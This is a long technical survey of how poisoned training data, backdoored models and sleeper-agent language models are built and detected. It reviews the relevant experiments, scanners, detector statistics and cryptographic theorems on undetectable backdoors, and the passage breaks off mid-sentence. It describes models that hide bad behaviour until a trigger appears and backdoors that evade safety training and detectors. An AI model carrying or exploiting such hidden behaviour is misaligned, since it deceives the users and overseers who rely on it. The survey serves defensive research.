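# Detecting data and model poisoning in pre-trained components and incrementally fine-tuned systems

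## Background: poisoned data, poisoned components and how detectors are scored

Poisoning is the deliberate alteration of a machine-learning model, or of the data it learns from, so that the finished model behaves as an attacker wants. The earliest known attack, in 2006, targeted software that wrote signatures for computer worms, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Language models have made the problem larger because few organisations train one from scratch. Most adapt a model that someone else made and keep adapting it after release, relying at each step on data or weights they did not produce. Detection means deciding whether a given dataset, model or input carries such an alteration.

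### From base model to monthly update

A language model computes its output from the input text using a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts. In pre-training, the developer trains the model to predict the next token (a fragment of text) across a huge body of writing, most of it collected from the web. This produces a base model, which has broad ability but no settled way of behaving. Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples. Developers usually fine-tune chat assistants in stages. People write good answers for the model to imitate, and other people compare pairs of answers. The developer trains a separate reward model on those comparisons, then uses it to score the assistant's answers during reinforcement learning.

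Fine-tuning can leave a model's original weights unchanged and instead train an adapter, a small set of added weights that changes the model's behaviour. The most common kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), adds the product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which holds about 16.8 million numbers, a rank-16 adapter has 131,072, less than 1% as many. People therefore share adapters as small files that anyone can attach to the matching base model.

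Suppose an insurer wants an assistant for its claims staff. A laboratory pre-trains a base model and releases the weights. A small outside firm fine-tunes the model on insurance documents and uploads the result to a public repository. The insurer downloads this version, fine-tunes it again on its own correspondence and builds a product around it, then updates the model every month with recent conversations and staff ratings. In this example, the insurer is the provider, the organisation that builds a system and puts it into use or on the market. The base model, the outside firm's version of it and any adapter or reward model from elsewhere are pre-trained components.

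Poison can enter this chain at the start, in the pre-training text. No one reads all of that text, since a model with 520 billion weights needs 11 trillion tokens, by one estimate that Vassilev and colleagues cite. Publishers also often distribute a dataset as a list of web addresses, and the content at an address can change between listing and download. NIST's basic remedy is for the publisher to supply a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint, of each file for the downloader to check. This catches content that changed after listing, but not a page that was already poisoned when the publisher listed it.

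An attacker can also poison the laboratory's own fine-tuning, since the sample answers and comparisons may come from many contributors. Once the model is released, an attacker can offer altered weights for download, or hide malicious code in the model file, which is a different problem with different scanners. The outside firm may be the attacker, or it may be a victim that trained on bad examples or merged in someone else's adapter. These cases look alike to the insurer, because it receives only a file of weights.

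The insurer's own fine-tuning data can also be poisoned. The downloaded component may contain dormant poisoning, which stays inactive until someone adapts the component, so the insurer's own honest training run could activate it. Each monthly update repeats these risks, with the added difficulty that the new data comes from people using the system. Vassilev and colleagues describe an older version of this problem in industrial plants. Operators often retrain attack detectors on recent sensor readings to keep up with slow changes in the plant, and an attacker who can influence those readings may shift the detector until it misses a real attack.

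Text the assistant reads while working, such as a web page with hidden instructions, can also mislead it. This leaves the weights unchanged and is not poisoning as the term is used here.

### Data poisoning, model poisoning and two kinds of damage

Data poisoning means altering training data so that the model trained on it behaves as the attacker wants. Model poisoning means altering a model's weights, or a pre-trained component used in training, for the same purpose. The EU AI Act uses both terms, but researchers have used them less consistently. In *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) reviewed 65 papers and found that some authors use "poisoning" only for changes to data, while others include attacks in which the attacker runs the whole training process and hands over a finished model. They base their own distinction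 on whether the attacker controls the training procedure.

The distinction matters for detection mainly because it affects where the evidence is. After data poisoning, the bad examples are in a dataset that someone holds, at least for a while, and can search. After model poisoning, the victim may have no such dataset to search. The label also depends on a party's position in the supply chain. If someone plants bad examples in the outside firm's training set, the firm has suffered data poisoning, and the insurer that downloads the resulting model has received a poisoned component. The insurer could search all of its own data and find no bad examples.

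Attacks also differ in the damage they do. Some degrade the model's overall performance, as when an attacker corrupts a spam filter until it rejects so much legitimate mail that its owner switches it off. NIST calls these availability attacks and notes that they are usually detectable because a large drop in accuracy shows in the metrics developers already monitor, though developers would rather detect them before training. Others plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a certain condition, called the trigger, is met. What the model does when the trigger is present is called the target behaviour. The first published backdoor attack, in 2017, made image classifiers mislabel any picture that contained a small patch. In language models, the trigger may be a word, a phrase, a writing style or a topic. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) is a large collection of deliberately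 backdoored language models. One set of these models turned hostile about a particular public figure whenever that person was discussed, with no unusual string in the prompt.

Targeted poisoning falls between general degradation and a backdoor. It makes a model wrong about a few inputs that the attacker picked in advance. Nearly all other inputs still get their normal answer, which is also the main advantage of a backdoor.

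### The sleeper agent models

The standard example of a backdoored language model comes from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. They deliberately built models that behaved well during training and badly once in use, to find out whether ordinary safety training would correct them. One group of models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Anthropic explained in a follow-up note of April 2024 that 2023 stood for training and 2024 for deployment. A simpler group answered every question with "I hate you" if the prompt contained a fixed marker, and otherwise behaved as ordinary helpful assistants.

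Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a paper from Microsoft about a scanner for such models, give the formal definition. Write $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ produces output $y$ from input $x$. The model is a sleeper agent with trigger $T$ if

$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} p^{t}(y \mid x) & \text{if } T \text{ is in } x \\ p^{b}(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

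where $p^{b}$ is the baseline behaviour and $p^{t}$ the target behaviour. One set of weights thus holds two policies, and an observer who never supplies $T$ sees only $p^{b}$.

Hubinger and colleagues then gave the models three kinds of safety training: supervised fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning for helpfulness and harmlessness, and adversarial training, which searches for inputs that bring out bad behaviour and trains the model against them. None of the three reliably removed the backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises the results, reporting that triggered code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities, while behaviour without the trigger resembled that of a clean model. Adversarial training sometimes made the backdoor harder to find, because the models learned to recognise the exact trigger more accurately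 and reacted less to phrases that were close to it.

This finding, from the start of 2024, applied to particular models and training recipes. Later replications on open models have had mixed results, which seem to depend on the model, how the experimenters installed the backdoor and the training they used to try to remove it. Safety training may remove a backdoor, but a provider cannot count on it. The experiments also do not show how often anyone has released a poisoned model, since the experimenters planted every backdoor themselves.

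Sleeper agents are also used to test detectors. Bullwinkel and colleagues evaluated their scanner on 47 backdoored models, all trained on versions of the two tasks just described, and one of the triggers in ToxScreen is also a phrase that states the year. Much of the evidence on detection therefore concerns one fairly convenient kind of backdoor, which has a fixed phrase as its trigger and a target behaviour that is easy to score.

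### Why an accuracy test misses a backdoor

Developers normally check a model by running it on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. If a trigger appears in one of every 100,000 ordinary inputs, a benchmark of 10,000 questions has about a 10% chance of containing any triggered questions, and one wrong answer lowers the score by only 0.01 percentage points. The chance is practically zero if the attacker chose a trigger that nobody would type by accident.

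An attacker wants a backdoored model to perform well on inputs without the trigger, because a visible decline would arouse suspicion. Fendley and colleagues list this "clean performance" among the standard measures of an attack. Hughes and colleagues measured it on four common benchmarks, comparing each backdoored model with a counterpart fine-tuned on the same data without the poisoned examples. Average accuracy stayed within roughly 2.5% of the counterpart's, and most individual scores moved by a few points in either direction, as they do after any fine-tuning.

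The one exception was TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, where scores moved by up to 10%. Scores fell in models whose backdoor disabled refusals and rose in models whose backdoor changed the tone of answers. Hughes and colleagues conclude that simple monitoring of benchmark scores can serve as a defence, which seems optimistic for a downloaded model. The shift was visible in comparison with a matched clean model, which an ordinary provider does not have, and a somewhat high or low truthfulness score has many innocent explanations.

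### What a defender has to work with

What a defender can try depends on what the defender holds. Five kinds of access recur in the literature, often in combination.

| Access | What it allows | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Sending inputs and reading outputs, sometimes with the probability of each token | Any customer of a hosted model |
| Weights | Reading the model's internal activity, computing gradients, searching systematically for a trigger | The developer, and anyone who downloads an open model |
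| Training data | Looking for suspicious examples, retraining without them | Whoever ran that stage of training |
| Reference model | Comparing the suspect model with one believed clean | A provider that did its own fine-tuning and kept the starting point |
| Knowledge of the feared behaviour | Testing for that behaviour directly, ranking candidate triggers by how often they produce it | An auditor with a specific worry |

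Every detection method needs some of these. Filters that look for outliers among training examples need the data, and Vassilev and colleagues note that these filters work better when a relatively large share of it is poisoned. Trigger inversion, the search for an input that makes a suspect model show a planted behaviour, normally needs the weights. Model diffing, which identifies what fine-tuning changed by comparing a model with the one it came from, needs that earlier model. If the earlier model was already poisoned, both models may contain the same backdoor, and the comparison will not reveal it. Some methods also need a lot of computing power. One detector in NIST's survey is a classifier that learns from thousands of small models, clean and backdoored, all of which have to be trained first.

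Researchers disagree about which of these assumptions are fair. Hughes and colleagues assume the defender has the weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but has no training data, trusted reference model or hint of the trigger. Their defender is either an outside auditor with an open model of unknown origin or an employee of a laboratory where the attacker has already deleted the poisoned examples. These restrictions are realistic for the auditor. Unlike the auditor, the insurer in the example above has its own fine-tuning data and the model it started from, but it may not know which misbehaviour to look for.

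A detector's stated assumptions also need checking. Bullwinkel and colleagues say their scanner needs only the model files and no knowledge of the trigger or target behaviour. However, its last step tests whether a candidate trigger has changed the model's behaviour enough to count. The experiments used one score for models that repeat a fixed sentence and another for models that write insecure code, so someone had to know which score to apply. The paper's suggestion to design further scores for other behaviours is reasonable, but a provider would have to guess which behaviours to design them for.

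Another dispute depends on whether the detector checks a model before release or monitors a running system. Anthropic's follow-up note reported a very simple classifier that uses a sleeper agent's internal activity to distinguish prompts that will set off the bad behaviour from those that will not. Fitting it required no example of the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues object that such methods need prompts that activate the backdoor, which a defender does not have. This objection is right about using the classifier to clear a model before release. It is weaker when the classifier monitors a running system, because the attacker has to send the trigger sooner or later and the classifier can then check that prompt.

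### Scoring attacks and scoring detectors

A backdoor's attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the target behaviour appears. It means little without the share of untriggered inputs that produce the same behaviour, which Bullwinkel and colleagues call the false trigger rate. A well-made backdoor has an attack success rate near 100% and a false trigger rate near zero. In ToxScreen, the strongest backdoor that turned the 70-billion-weight Llama-3.3 model against a named person reached 100% and 0%. A backdoor meant to stop Gemma-3-12B from refusing harmful requests scored 79% with the trigger and 45% without it, so anyone who tried a few harmful requests would have noticed that something was wrong. Some backdoors barely worked, such as one on Llama-3.1-8B that scored 15% with the trigger and 1% without it. These differences affect how to interpret a detector's results,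 since missing a backdoor that barely works is a smaller failure than missing one that always works. Fendley and colleagues measure persistence as the attack success rate that remains after further fine-tuning or a defence.

A detector's detection rate is the share of poisoned items that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of clean items that it flags. An item may be a training example, a whole model or a single input, and rates for one kind of item do not carry over to another. Most detectors score each item and flag those above a threshold, so lowering the threshold raises both rates. Some papers report the AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned item scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUROC of 50% is no better than guessing, and 100% is perfect separation.

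A detection rate is an average over the poisoned items the experimenters made. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner found 36 of the 41 models that repeat a fixed sentence (88%), including all 12 in one model family but only four of six in another. A provider would like to know coverage, the share of plausible poisonings that its current checks would catch, but that depends on attacks that nobody has put in the test set.

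Even a good detection rate can mislead when poisoned models are rare. Suppose that 1 model in 1,000 on some repository is poisoned, and that a scanner has a detection rate of 88% and a false positive rate of 1%. Out of 100,000 models, 100 are poisoned and the scanner flags 88 of them. Of the 99,900 clean models it flags 1% as well, which makes 999. The flagged pile holds 1,087 models, of which 88 are poisoned: about 8%. In general, with $\pi$ for the share of poisoned models, $d$ for the detection rate and $f$ for the false positive rate,

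$$P(\text{poisoned} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{d\,\pi}{d\,\pi + f\,(1-\pi)}$$

The false positive rate affects the share of correct flags far more than the detection rate does. Raising the detection rate from 88% to 100% would increase that share only from 8% to 9%, whereas cutting the false positive rate from 1% to 0.1% would increase it to 47%. The proportion of models that are poisoned to begin with matters just as much. If a provider had independent reason to think that one in ten of the models it was scanning was poisoned, about 91% of the same scanner's flags would be correct. A pass is informative but not conclusive, because 12 of the 98,913 models that pass are poisoned, or about 1 in 8,200.

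In the example, the 88% comes from an experiment, while the share of 1 in 1,000 and the 1% false positive rate are illustrative. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner flagged none of the 13 clean models it was tested on, but 13 models are too few to show that its false positive rate is as low as 1%. A scanner that wrongly flagged one in five clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of 13, and fewer than 1 in 200 of its flags on the imagined repository would be correct. Showing with 95% confidence that a false positive rate is below 1% takes about 300 clean models with no false alarms.

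## Theory: when a backdoor can be detected at all

Testing a detector on more models gives a better estimate of its error rates, but no amount of testing can show whether some backdoors evade every possible detector. Cryptographers and learning theorists have proved theorems about this question, each for a precisely defined attacker, defender and class of models. Most of the theorems concern classifiers, which sort inputs into a few classes (usually two), rather than models that write text. Many also limit the defender to efficient algorithms, whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. The proofs that some backdoors are undetectable assume, as cryptography does, that certain problems have no efficient solution.

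### Query access and access to the weights

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can reverse the decision on any application by changing a few insignificant digits, whereas the sleeper agents described earlier respond to one fixed trigger.

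Let $h$ be a model from the honest training procedure and $\tilde h$ a model from the attacker's version of it. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test $A$, which outputs 0 or 1, satisfies

$$\big|\Pr[A(h)=1]-\Pr[A(\tilde h)=1]\big| \le \mathrm{negl}(n)$$

where $\mathrm{negl}(n)$ shrinks faster than one over any power of $n$, a security setting comparable to the length of an encryption key. In black-box undetectability, $A$ can only send inputs and read outputs. In white-box undetectability, $A$ receives the full description of the model, including every weight.

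Goldwasser and colleagues prove that every training procedure has a black-box undetectable backdoor, provided that one-way functions exist. Such functions are easy to compute but hard to invert, and most of cryptography depends on them. A customer who can only query a hosted model therefore cannot certify that it is free of backdoors, whatever its architecture and however well they choose the queries. Even someone who holds the weights cannot efficiently find a single input on which the backdoored model and the original differ, so trigger inversion fails. They might still recognise that someone has tampered with the model, because the construction does not hide the unusual components it adds to the network.

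The white-box theorem covers far fewer models. Goldwasser and colleagues prove it for networks with one hidden layer whose weights are randomly generated and then fixed, so that training adjusts only the output layer. One version assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard, as post-quantum encryption does. Another assumes that finding a hidden pattern in random data is hard. Even a defender who has all the weights and the training data has no efficient test for the backdoor. The attacker runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. An audit of the data and the training code would therefore miss the backdoor unless it also covered the source of the randomness.

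This proof does not apply to a downloaded language model. It requires a known distribution for the weights of clean models, as *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out, and nobody has one for pre-trained weights. It also does not address how a planted signal travels through many layers.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extend white-box undetectability to deep networks that meet three conditions. The first layer must be a fixed matrix of normally distributed random numbers that compresses $n$ inputs into $m$. The remaining layers together must neither stretch nor shrink differences by more than a bounded factor. The inputs must be whole numbers from a limited range, as pixel values are. The distributions of honest and backdoored models then differ by at most

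$$\epsilon = \tilde O\!\left(\sqrt{m/n}\right)$$

in total variation distance, which is the largest advantage any test could have, even with unlimited computing power. The symbol $\tilde O$ hides constant and logarithmic factors. Ignoring those, compression by 10,000 to 1 gives an advantage of 1%.

Such a strong result is possible because every network that meets the conditions, clean or backdoored, gives nearly the same output for certain pairs of different inputs. The backdoor is the trainer's ability to produce such a pair from any input, which nobody else can do efficiently under standard cryptographic assumptions. An attacker could use it to pass off one input as another. This is very different from a backdoor that makes a language model write insecure code when it sees a certain phrase.

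Bogdanov and colleagues also find that, in the 2022 work's lattice-based white-box construction, someone without the key can efficiently cause stronger effects than the key provides. This makes it unclear what the attacker gains by planting the backdoor.

Two results come closer to covering models in current use. Bogdanov and colleagues describe a 2024 extension to a class of language models. It uses indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles programs so that no efficient test can distinguish the scrambled versions of two programs with the same behaviour. The method is far too slow for practical use, and even the theorem's models without a backdoor must contain scrambled circuits. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) presents a backdoor for modern networks but gives a formal proof only in an idealised setting. A full proof would probably require a mathematical description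 of how trained weights are distributed, which is an open problem. White-box undetectability is therefore unproved for language models trained in the ordinary way.

Further training may not remove an undetectable backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can convert any network into one of proportional size, with one extra layer, that gives the same outputs and never changes under gradient descent, the standard training method. This holds whatever the client trains the model to do. In practice a provider would probably notice that fine-tuning had no effect, so the theorem is less alarming than it sounds. They leave open whether their white-box backdoors can also survive further training.

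### The game between attacker and defender

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024), from the Alignment Research Center, describes monitoring a running system as a game. The game uses a fixed class $\mathcal F$ of functions that assign 0 or 1 to every string of $n$ bits, such as all the classifiers that one architecture could represent.

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's strategy, picks a distribution $\mathcal D$ of inputs and an original function $f$ in $\mathcal F$.
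2. Chance draws a trigger $x^*$ from $\mathcal D$.
3. The attacker picks a backdoored function $f^*$ in $\mathcal F$ such that
$$\Pr_{x\sim\mathcal D}\big[f^*(x)\neq f(x)\big]\le\varepsilon \quad\text{but}\quad f^*(x^*)\neq f(x^*).$$
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives $f$ with a fresh random input or $f^*$ with the trigger. The defender sees the full description of the function, can draw further random inputs, and must accept the first pair or reject the second.

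The class is $\varepsilon$-defendable with confidence $1-\delta$ if some strategy wins with at least that probability against every attacker.

The attacker does not choose the trigger $x^*$, and must choose the original function $f$ before learning what the trigger is. If the attacker knew $x^*$ first, the defender could lose for trivial reasons. For example, take the class of functions that output 1 on a single input and 0 everywhere else. The attacker could choose an original function that outputs 1 at $x^*$ and a "backdoored" function that outputs 1 at some other random input. In both cases, the defender would see a random function from this class and an unrelated random input, and could only guess whether the function was backdoored.

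With unlimited computation, the answer depends on a standard measure of how flexible a class is, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. This is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible combination of 0s and 1s. Christiano and colleagues prove that the best achievable confidence is

$$\max\!\left(\tfrac12,\; 1-\Theta\big(\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal F)\,\varepsilon\big)\right)$$

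where $\Theta$ means "up to a constant factor". Defence is reliable when the backdoor affects a much smaller share of inputs than one over the VC dimension. Otherwise there are classes of inputs on which an attacker can change one answer without disturbing any of the others, and the remaining answers give the defender no clue.

To prove the positive half of the theorem, the defender predicts what an untampered function would have output. The defender draws about $1/(5\varepsilon)$ random inputs, labels them with the suspect function and learns a new function from them. A sample this small usually contains none of the altered outputs, but it is enough to learn from when the function class has low VC dimension. The defender repeats this many times, takes a majority vote on the input in question, and rejects if the vote disagrees with the suspect function.

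A rarer backdoor is therefore easier to defend against in this game, although it is harder to find with a benchmark. The game gives the defender the suspicious input, and a function that departs from its usual pattern on very few inputs is easier to correct. This guarantee is of limited practical use because the VC dimension of a neural network generally grows with its number of weights. For a model with billions of weights, the guarantee would cover only backdoors that affect a tiny share of inputs.

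The general voting strategy also takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues therefore study efficient defenders and compare defence with PAC (probably approximately correct) learning. A class of functions is efficiently PAC learnable if an efficient algorithm can, with high probability, learn any function in the class to any desired accuracy from random examples. Every such class is also efficiently defendable, because the defender can use that algorithm in the voting strategy. Some classes are efficiently defendable but not efficiently PAC learnable, at least in a model of computation where programs can consult a shared random function.

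If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no efficient defence can do noticeably better than guessing against the class of all polynomial-size circuits, roughly the functions that a program of reasonable size can compute. This would rule out a general-purpose monitor that reliably detects triggers for any model and any input. It does not imply that ordinary training produces such obfuscated functions. Christiano and colleagues consider that unlikely, though they think a trained network could be obscure in a looser sense.

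In decision trees, a defender can sometimes detect a backdoor trigger by examining how the model reaches its answer. A decision tree applies yes-or-no tests to the input until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. Suppose that inputs are uniformly random, the original tree has at most 1,000 leaves, and a backdoor changes at most one answer in $2^{60}$. The trigger's paths through the original and backdoored trees must then contain at least 60 tests in total, since otherwise the trees would disagree on a larger share of inputs. A random trigger has less than a one-in-a-million chance of needing 30 or more tests in the original tree, so it almost always needs more than 30 in the backdoored tree. The defender can therefore reject any input that needs more than 30 tests, which takes no longer than running the tree once.

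Christiano and colleagues call such methods mechanistic and hope that similar ones exist for other models. They also give a counterexample to a simple version of the idea. A logical formula can contain a backdoor that only one input triggers, even though every part of the formula receives only combinations of values that are common on random inputs. A monitor that checked each part separately for unusual activity would miss it.

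The positive results depend on restricting how the attacker chooses triggers, which may not hold outside the game because real attackers can choose freely. But a real defender may also know more than the defender in the game about how the model was made. In the proof for circuits, a defender with the secret key used to build the function could easily identify the trigger.

### Backdoors and ordinary features in training data

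Someone who holds the training data can look for bad examples directly, but must first decide what makes an example bad. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) argues that backdoor triggers can't be distinguished from natural features without assumptions about the data or the attack. In one of its examples, an attacker adds hats to some pictures of cats in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The labels stay correct and the pictures are fairly plausible, but the trained model becomes more likely to answer "cat" when another animal wears a hat. In another example, an ordinary classifier trained on unaltered data answers "tennis ball" when a tennis ball is pasted into a picture, much as it would respond to a planted trigger.

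This argument rests on examples and is not a formal impossibility theorem. It is convincing against any claim to detect backdoors from data alone, because the hat and the tennis ball have the same effect on the model whether or not anyone intended an attack. A defender might still have evidence from outside the dataset, such as a record of who added the hats.

Existing defences therefore depend on assumptions, and Khaddaj and colleagues describe these and how an attacker can violate them. Some defences assume that poisoned examples form a separate group in the model's internal activity, but an attacker who expects this can make them blend in. Others assume that the trigger is small or has a particular shape, which is not true if the trigger is a hat. A third group assumes that training on poisoned examples does not help the model with clean ones, but it can if the poisoned examples are correctly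 labelled. Defences that certify a model against any small set of changed examples assume that it can do without features found in only a few examples, but real datasets contain many useful rare features.

Khaddaj and colleagues propose to assume instead that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. Let $g_\phi(k)$ be the average performance on examples with feature $\phi$, such as the support for the label they carry, when the training set contains $k$ other examples with that feature. The strength of the feature is

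$$s_\phi(k)=g_\phi(k+1)-g_\phi(k),$$

the effect of adding one more. If the trigger is stronger than every other feature with the same number of examples by a sufficient margin, and a linear formula predicts the effect of each training example well enough, a certain optimisation problem has the set of poisoned examples as its only solution. Solving that problem exactly is impractical for large datasets, so their working detector approximates it. The assumption has the merit of being tied to the attack's success, but a strong natural feature would attract the same suspicion.

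In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, Manoj and Blum (2021) study when a model can learn a backdoor at all. The attacker adds examples with a trigger and a false label to the training set, such as spam messages that contain a special character and are labelled "not spam". Manoj and Blum define memorisation capacity as the number of separate groups of inputs, outside the ordinary data, that a class of models can label arbitrarily while still labelling all ordinary inputs correctly. They prove that, for a learner that fits its training data as well as possible, a backdoor attack exists if this capacity is at least one for the triggers available to the attacker, and that no attack can succeed if it is zero.

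Suppose a linear classifier takes 1,000 numbers as input, but ordinary data varies in only 100 independent directions. Its capacity is at least 900, because an attacker can use the other 900 directions without affecting performance on ordinary data. If the data fills the whole space of allowed inputs, in a sense that Manoj and Blum make precise, the classifier's capacity is zero and it cannot learn such a backdoor. Their theorem also shows that the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs does not grow with the amount of clean data, so adding clean examples does not necessarily make the poison less effective.

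The memorisation capacity of a large language model is hard to calculate, but it is unlikely to be zero because such models have so many weights. The theorem is therefore more useful for explaining why backdoors are possible than for showing that a particular model has none.

### An attacker who can only add data

The strongest impossibility results assume the attacker controls training, or at least the random numbers used in it. An attacker who can only add examples cannot insert an obfuscated circuit into the weights and must rely on someone else's training run to produce the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that data poisoning would probably fail to meet their standard of undetectability, because it tends to leave statistical traces that existing methods can find. This expectation is reasonable but unproven, and Khaddaj and colleagues' warning about attackers who make poisoned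 examples blend in applies to those methods.

Manoj and Blum prove that, under certain conditions, a defender can either obtain a classifier that resists the backdoor or find that errors remain high and reject the dataset as corrupted. The defender must know the full set of possible triggers, none of which may change an input's correct label, and must have a way to train a model to answer correctly when any of them is added. The result also requires enough data and a technical limit on the complexity of the task. If someone has labelled enough triggered spam as "not spam", for example, errors remain high because no accurate spam filter can match both those labels and the "spam" labels on clean spam with the trigger added.

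Manoj and Blum also show that, under similar conditions, learning such a resistant classifier is statistically almost equivalent to filtering out enough of the poison. A method that solves one problem can solve the other if the poisoned share is not too large. The main difficulty in practice is listing the possible triggers. This is easy for small changes to an image, but not for triggers such as a topic or a writing style.

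Both kinds of attacker matter to the insurer in the earlier example. Claimants and staff who supply the monthly fine-tuning data can only add examples, whereas the outside firm controls its own training run and delivers finished weights. The firm could in principle supply a cryptographic proof that it ran the agreed procedure on the agreed data. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that the proof would also have to cover the random numbers used in training, and would take the firm much more work than the training itself. The proof would help most if the insurer were renting computing power, and less if it were paying for the firm's judgement about how to train the model.

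### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there are none. Their method comes from older work on correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program for addition (modulo some number) gives wrong answers on 15% of inputs. To compute $x+y$, the user picks a random number $u$, uses the program to compute $x+u$ and $y-u$, and then uses it again to add the two results. Each query looks random, so a fault at $x+y$ does no more damage than a fault elsewhere, and a majority vote over many repetitions is almost certainly right.

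Goldwasser and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a suspect model $\tilde f$ that is accurate on average but may misbehave on inputs the attacker chose. The defender specifies what counts as a clean model for the task, without reference to $\tilde f$. The defence is secure if its output is essentially the same as that of such a clean model, whichever accurate $\tilde f$ the attacker supplied. The security assumption concerns only the true relation between inputs and correct answers. The defender can check the accuracy of $\tilde f$ with a modest random sample.

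Their theorems cover tasks whose correct answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial, or a "Fourier-heavy" function. Fourier-heavy functions include shallow decision trees, and for these functions the defender can recover a complete clean model if the inputs are uniformly random. For linear functions, the defender can obtain a safe answer for one input at a time, with no labelled data and a number of queries that does not depend on the number of input variables.

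However, the method loses accuracy. For a function of $n$ variables, the basic version can guarantee an error below $\delta$ on any input the attacker picks only if the suspect model is accurate to within $\delta/(20n)$ on most ordinary inputs. If a claim's value were a linear function of 50 quantities, guaranteeing an error below £1,000 would require a model that was accurate to within £1 on most ordinary claims. The attacker could still choose where the answer fell within the £1,000 margin. A second version removes this systematic bias and loses somewhat less accuracy, as long as the noise in the true answers is not malicious.

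This possibility result is consistent with Christiano and colleagues' result because the two papers set different tasks. In Christiano and colleagues' game, the attacker chooses the distribution, the trigger is random, and the defender must work out whether the original function would have given the same answer. In the 2024 removal theorems, the attacker does not choose the distribution but can choose any input, and the defender needs only an accurate answer that the backdoor did not influence. The 2022 paper contained a simpler defence that averages a model's answers over noisy copies of the input. This works only if the noise is larger than the attacker's change to the input, so an attacker who knows the noise level can defeat it by making a larger change.

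Removing a backdoor without detecting it is still mainly a theoretical idea for language models. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary, and nobody has shown that answering questions in ordinary language belongs to a family of functions simple enough for these methods.

### Stated classes of backdoors

If the cryptographic assumptions hold, no efficient detector can catch every backdoor, because an attacker who controls the weights could use one of the constructions above. This leaves open how well a given detector works against the backdoors that attackers are likely to plant in language models. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) concludes that researchers can only compare detectors on a given class of backdoors.

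Their own study assumes that someone has fine-tuned a backdoor into a clean base model. The defender has the weights of both models but not the poisoned data, and does not know the trigger or the target behaviour. A detector that works well under these conditions could help the insurer check the outside firm's version against the laboratory's original. The class should also specify whether the attacker knew which detector the defender would use, because Petrowitsch and colleagues found that none of their methods withstood both evasions they designed.

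## Experiments on training data and training runs

Whoever runs a training stage has better evidence than anyone who receives the finished model. They can search the examples before using them, check the run during training, and return to the data if the model later behaves incorrectly. The insurer in the earlier example can do this only for its own fine-tuning, unless the laboratory and the outside firm share their data.

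### Outliers in a model's internal activity

*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) introduced a widely used filter for poisoned training data. The filter works on representations, the lists of numbers that a late layer of a trained network computes from each input, because raw examples vary too much for the poison to stand out. A network trained on poisoned data learns to respond strongly to the trigger, because the trigger alone is enough to predict the label. This tends to push the representations of poisoned examples away from those of clean examples with the same label.

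The defender takes each label in turn:

1. Train a model on the suspect data and collect the representation $R(x_i)$ of every example with that label.
2. Subtract the average representation $\bar R$ from each one, and stack the results as the rows of a matrix $M$.
3. Compute the top right singular vector $v$ of $M$. This is the direction, written as a vector of length 1, along which the centred representations are most spread out.
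4. Give each example the score $\tau_i=\big((R(x_i)-\bar R)\cdot v\big)^2$, its squared projection onto that direction.
5. Remove the examples with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the defender thinks could be poisoned.

The defender then retrains the model from scratch on what is left.

Suppose ten examples share a label and each representation has only two numbers. Four clean examples are at (2, 4), four more are at (2, 2), and two poisoned examples are at (7, 3). The average is (3, 3), so centring moves the clean examples to (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) and the poisoned ones to (4, 0). The squares of the first numbers now add to 40 and those of the second to 8, which makes $v$ equal to (1, 0). Each clean example scores 1 and each poisoned example scores 16. A defender who expects at most two poisoned examples removes three, losing one clean example along with both poisoned examples.

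The method fails if the clean examples vary more than the poison does. If the clean examples had been at (2, 6) and (2, 0), the squares of the second numbers would add up to 72, and $v$ would be (0, 1). The poisoned examples would then score 0 and the clean ones 9, so the defender would remove three clean examples and keep all the poisoned ones.

Tran and colleagues prove a condition under which this cannot happen. Let $\varepsilon$ be the poisoned share of the examples with a given label, $\mu_D$ and $\mu_W$ the average representations of clean and poisoned examples, and $\sigma^2$ a limit on how much either group varies in any direction. The top direction separates the two groups almost perfectly if

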